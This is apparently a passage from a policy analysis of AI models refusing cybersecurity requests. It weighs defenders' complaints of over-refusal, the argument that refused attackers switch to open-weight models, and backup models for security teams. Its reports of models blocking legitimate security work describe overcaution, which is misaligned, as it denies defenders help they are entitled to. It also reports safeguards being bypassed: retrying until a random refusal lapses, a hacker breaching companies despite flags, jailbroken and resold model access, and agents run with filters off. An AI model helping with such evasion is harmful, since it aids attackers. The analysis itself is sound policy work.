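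Inconsistent refusals favour people who keep trying. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time, at random, someone who asks once has a 20% chance of getting help, but someone who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting it at least once. A developer can treat repeated attempts as a warning sign, as OpenAI does, but it would then also flag honest researchers who reword a request because their earlier wording stopped working. Some of the inconsistency may not have been random. Anthropic had put a stricter classifier on Fable 5 at the start of July, so a request that worked in June could have failed after the change.

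Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, said that trying to exploit a suspected flaw is often the only convincing way to find out whether it is dangerous. The flaw may be in code that an attacker can't reach, may depend on a rare configuration or may not allow the damage that its finder fears. He compared the technique to a hammer, which builders need but which can also be a weapon. His argument supports a harmless crash test better than a complete exploit, though for some flaws a crash doesn't show how much an attacker could do.

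The researchers wanted different things. Paolo Stagno of the security company Crowdfense called the verification programs infantilising, but he had another reason to look for flaws and write exploits with local models. He didn't want valuable findings to leak from someone else's servers, so looser filters would not bring that work back. Giuseppe Cali uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools, but looks for the flaws himself. The most serious complaint came from an employee of a smartphone component maker, who was outside Anthropic's program and said the tools became almost useless as soon as they detected security work.

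A journalist chose these few people to interview, so their views don't show how many researchers have switched. Some of the complaints are out of date because Fable 5.1 has looser limits than Fable 5, but Anley's objection still applies to GPT-6 Astra's default limits.

CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* observes that a block can itself be a sign of a flaw in the code. The model's developer can't prevent this merely by leaving the refusal unexplained, because a skilled attacker may still learn something from it while an ordinary owner learns nothing.

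### Whether attackers simply switch models

Critics of refusals often argue that attackers who are refused can use an open-weight model instead, so refusals mostly hinder honest users (the displacement argument). In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) concludes that governments should worry less about safeguards on commercial models and prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

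Honest users can download open-weight models too, so what matters is who switches, and how much of the work the open model can do. Let *s* be the share of refused attackers who switch and *c* the share of the harm they can still do. A refusal then prevents

1 − *s* × *c*

of the harm. If *t* is the share of honest users who switch, and the open model does their work equally well, the refusal costs them 1 − *t* × *c* of the benefit. With invented figures:

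| Task | Attackers who switch | Honest users who switch | What the open model can still do | Harm prevented | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, and everyone can switch easily | 90% | 90% | 80% | 28% | 28% |
| Ordinary, but few honest users switch | 90% | 30% | 80% | 28% | 76% |
| Advanced, and few honest users switch | 90% | 30% | 10% | 91% | 97% |

If attackers and honest users switch to open models equally easily, those models weaken the case for refusing and the case for helping by the same proportion, so the best policy doesn't change. If attackers switch more often, an ordinary attack has to be about 2.7 times as harmful to justify a refusal as it would if no open model existed. For advanced tasks that the open model can rarely do, its existence barely changes that threshold. The displacement argument is therefore good for ordinary audits if honest users switch less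 often, but weak for the hardest exploits.

Honest users are probably slower to switch models. Bianco notes that Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business, and that most organisations don't have that expertise. The owner of a small shop may not know that such models exist. But switching is not very hard for an ordinary audit, as the engineer who finished his repair with GLM 5.3 found.

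Evidence about attackers is mixed. Hyrax (2026) recounts research by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, on an attacker who first tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but gave them only minor tasks and used DeepSeek for the main work. This fits the displacement argument if the attacker chose DeepSeek because of refusals, but cost or convenience could also explain the choice.

Uren's own example supports the opposite conclusion. A hacker of modest skill broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The two models flagged a total of ten policy violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and none of the flags stopped him for long. He didn't need an open-weight model because the commercial models hardly hindered him, though Uren may be right that he could have done the same with one by June. Both commercial models are older than the filters that Anthropic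 and OpenAI introduced during 2026, so the case provides little evidence about whether those filters would have stopped him.

WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that commercial safeguards would never have detected the attacker. This is true because the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own agents, whose filters OpenAI had turned off to test what they could do, and not a criminal who had switched to an open model. The incident is better evidence of how dangerous a leading model can be without safeguards, which WWT also acknowledges.

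### How far behind open models are

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barry compares models on a combined index of security tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as the best closed-weight models did six to seven months earlier. Lee found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that the model could turn some published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update.

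At the current pace, models improve a lot in half a year. The simulated network that Mythos Preview broke into for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in April was small and weakly defended. By December, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two models with their safeguards off had broken into the institute's hardest network, which has no deliberate way in. An attacker limited to an open model is probably much less able to break into a well-protected target than one using either of these models.

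If the gap stays the same size, refusing the hardest requests keeps each new ability from attackers for roughly half a year, and a delay that short can't justify a permanent refusal. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, argued in response to the Hugging Face case that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models readily do. This is a sensible rule for log analysis and simple audits, and it resembles Anthropic's own category of flaws that other tools can already find. But it doesn't justify loosening the limits on tasks that the Chinese models can't yet do.

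### What British officials see attackers using

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defending themselves, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The NCSC attributes the rise to attackers running software originally built for authorized security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground markets also sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services.

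The use of open models supports the displacement argument. The trade in resold access fits it less well, because people would have little reason to pay criminals for closed models if free ones were just as good for everything they wanted to do. Some buyers, though, may lack the hardware to run an open model or want a lower price. The NCSC doesn't say how many attackers use each route.

Limits that depend on the account are easier to evade through resold access than limits that apply to everyone. A request that arrives through a reseller still passes through the developer's filters, and the model can still refuse it. But the developer sees the identity and history of the account holder, who may be an honest customer whose key someone has stolen.

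According to the NCSC, the attackers aren't exploiting new kinds of weakness, and good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. That strengthens the case for helping with ordinary audits, which look for familiar flaws. Safeguards on advanced work may still be useful, because the NCSC can count only the attacks that took place, not any the safeguards prevented.

### Keeping a second model ready

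Hugging Face advises security teams to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a capable model that they can run themselves. Bianco agrees, and Antipov lists cheaper alternatives. An organisation can rent computers to run a model of its choice, send only the refused requests to a backup model, or share a model with others in its industry. A shared model needs rules on who gets priority, since a large attack could hit several of the organisations sharing it at once.

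This is good advice for a company with a security team, but it leaves defenders to work around refusals and doesn't help those who can't afford a security team. The backup also needs testing on the team's real work, because a model that never refuses can still misread a log, and an investigator who trusts it may cancel the wrong credentials.

Bianco also recommends that teams measure how often models refuse their requests. Such records would help a team decide when it needs a backup. Individual complaints can't show how often models refuse defenders, but published records from many teams would, at least for verified defenders doing known work. Developers need these reports too, because they may not be able to tell a blocked investigator from a blocked attacker. Hugging Face said in July that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.
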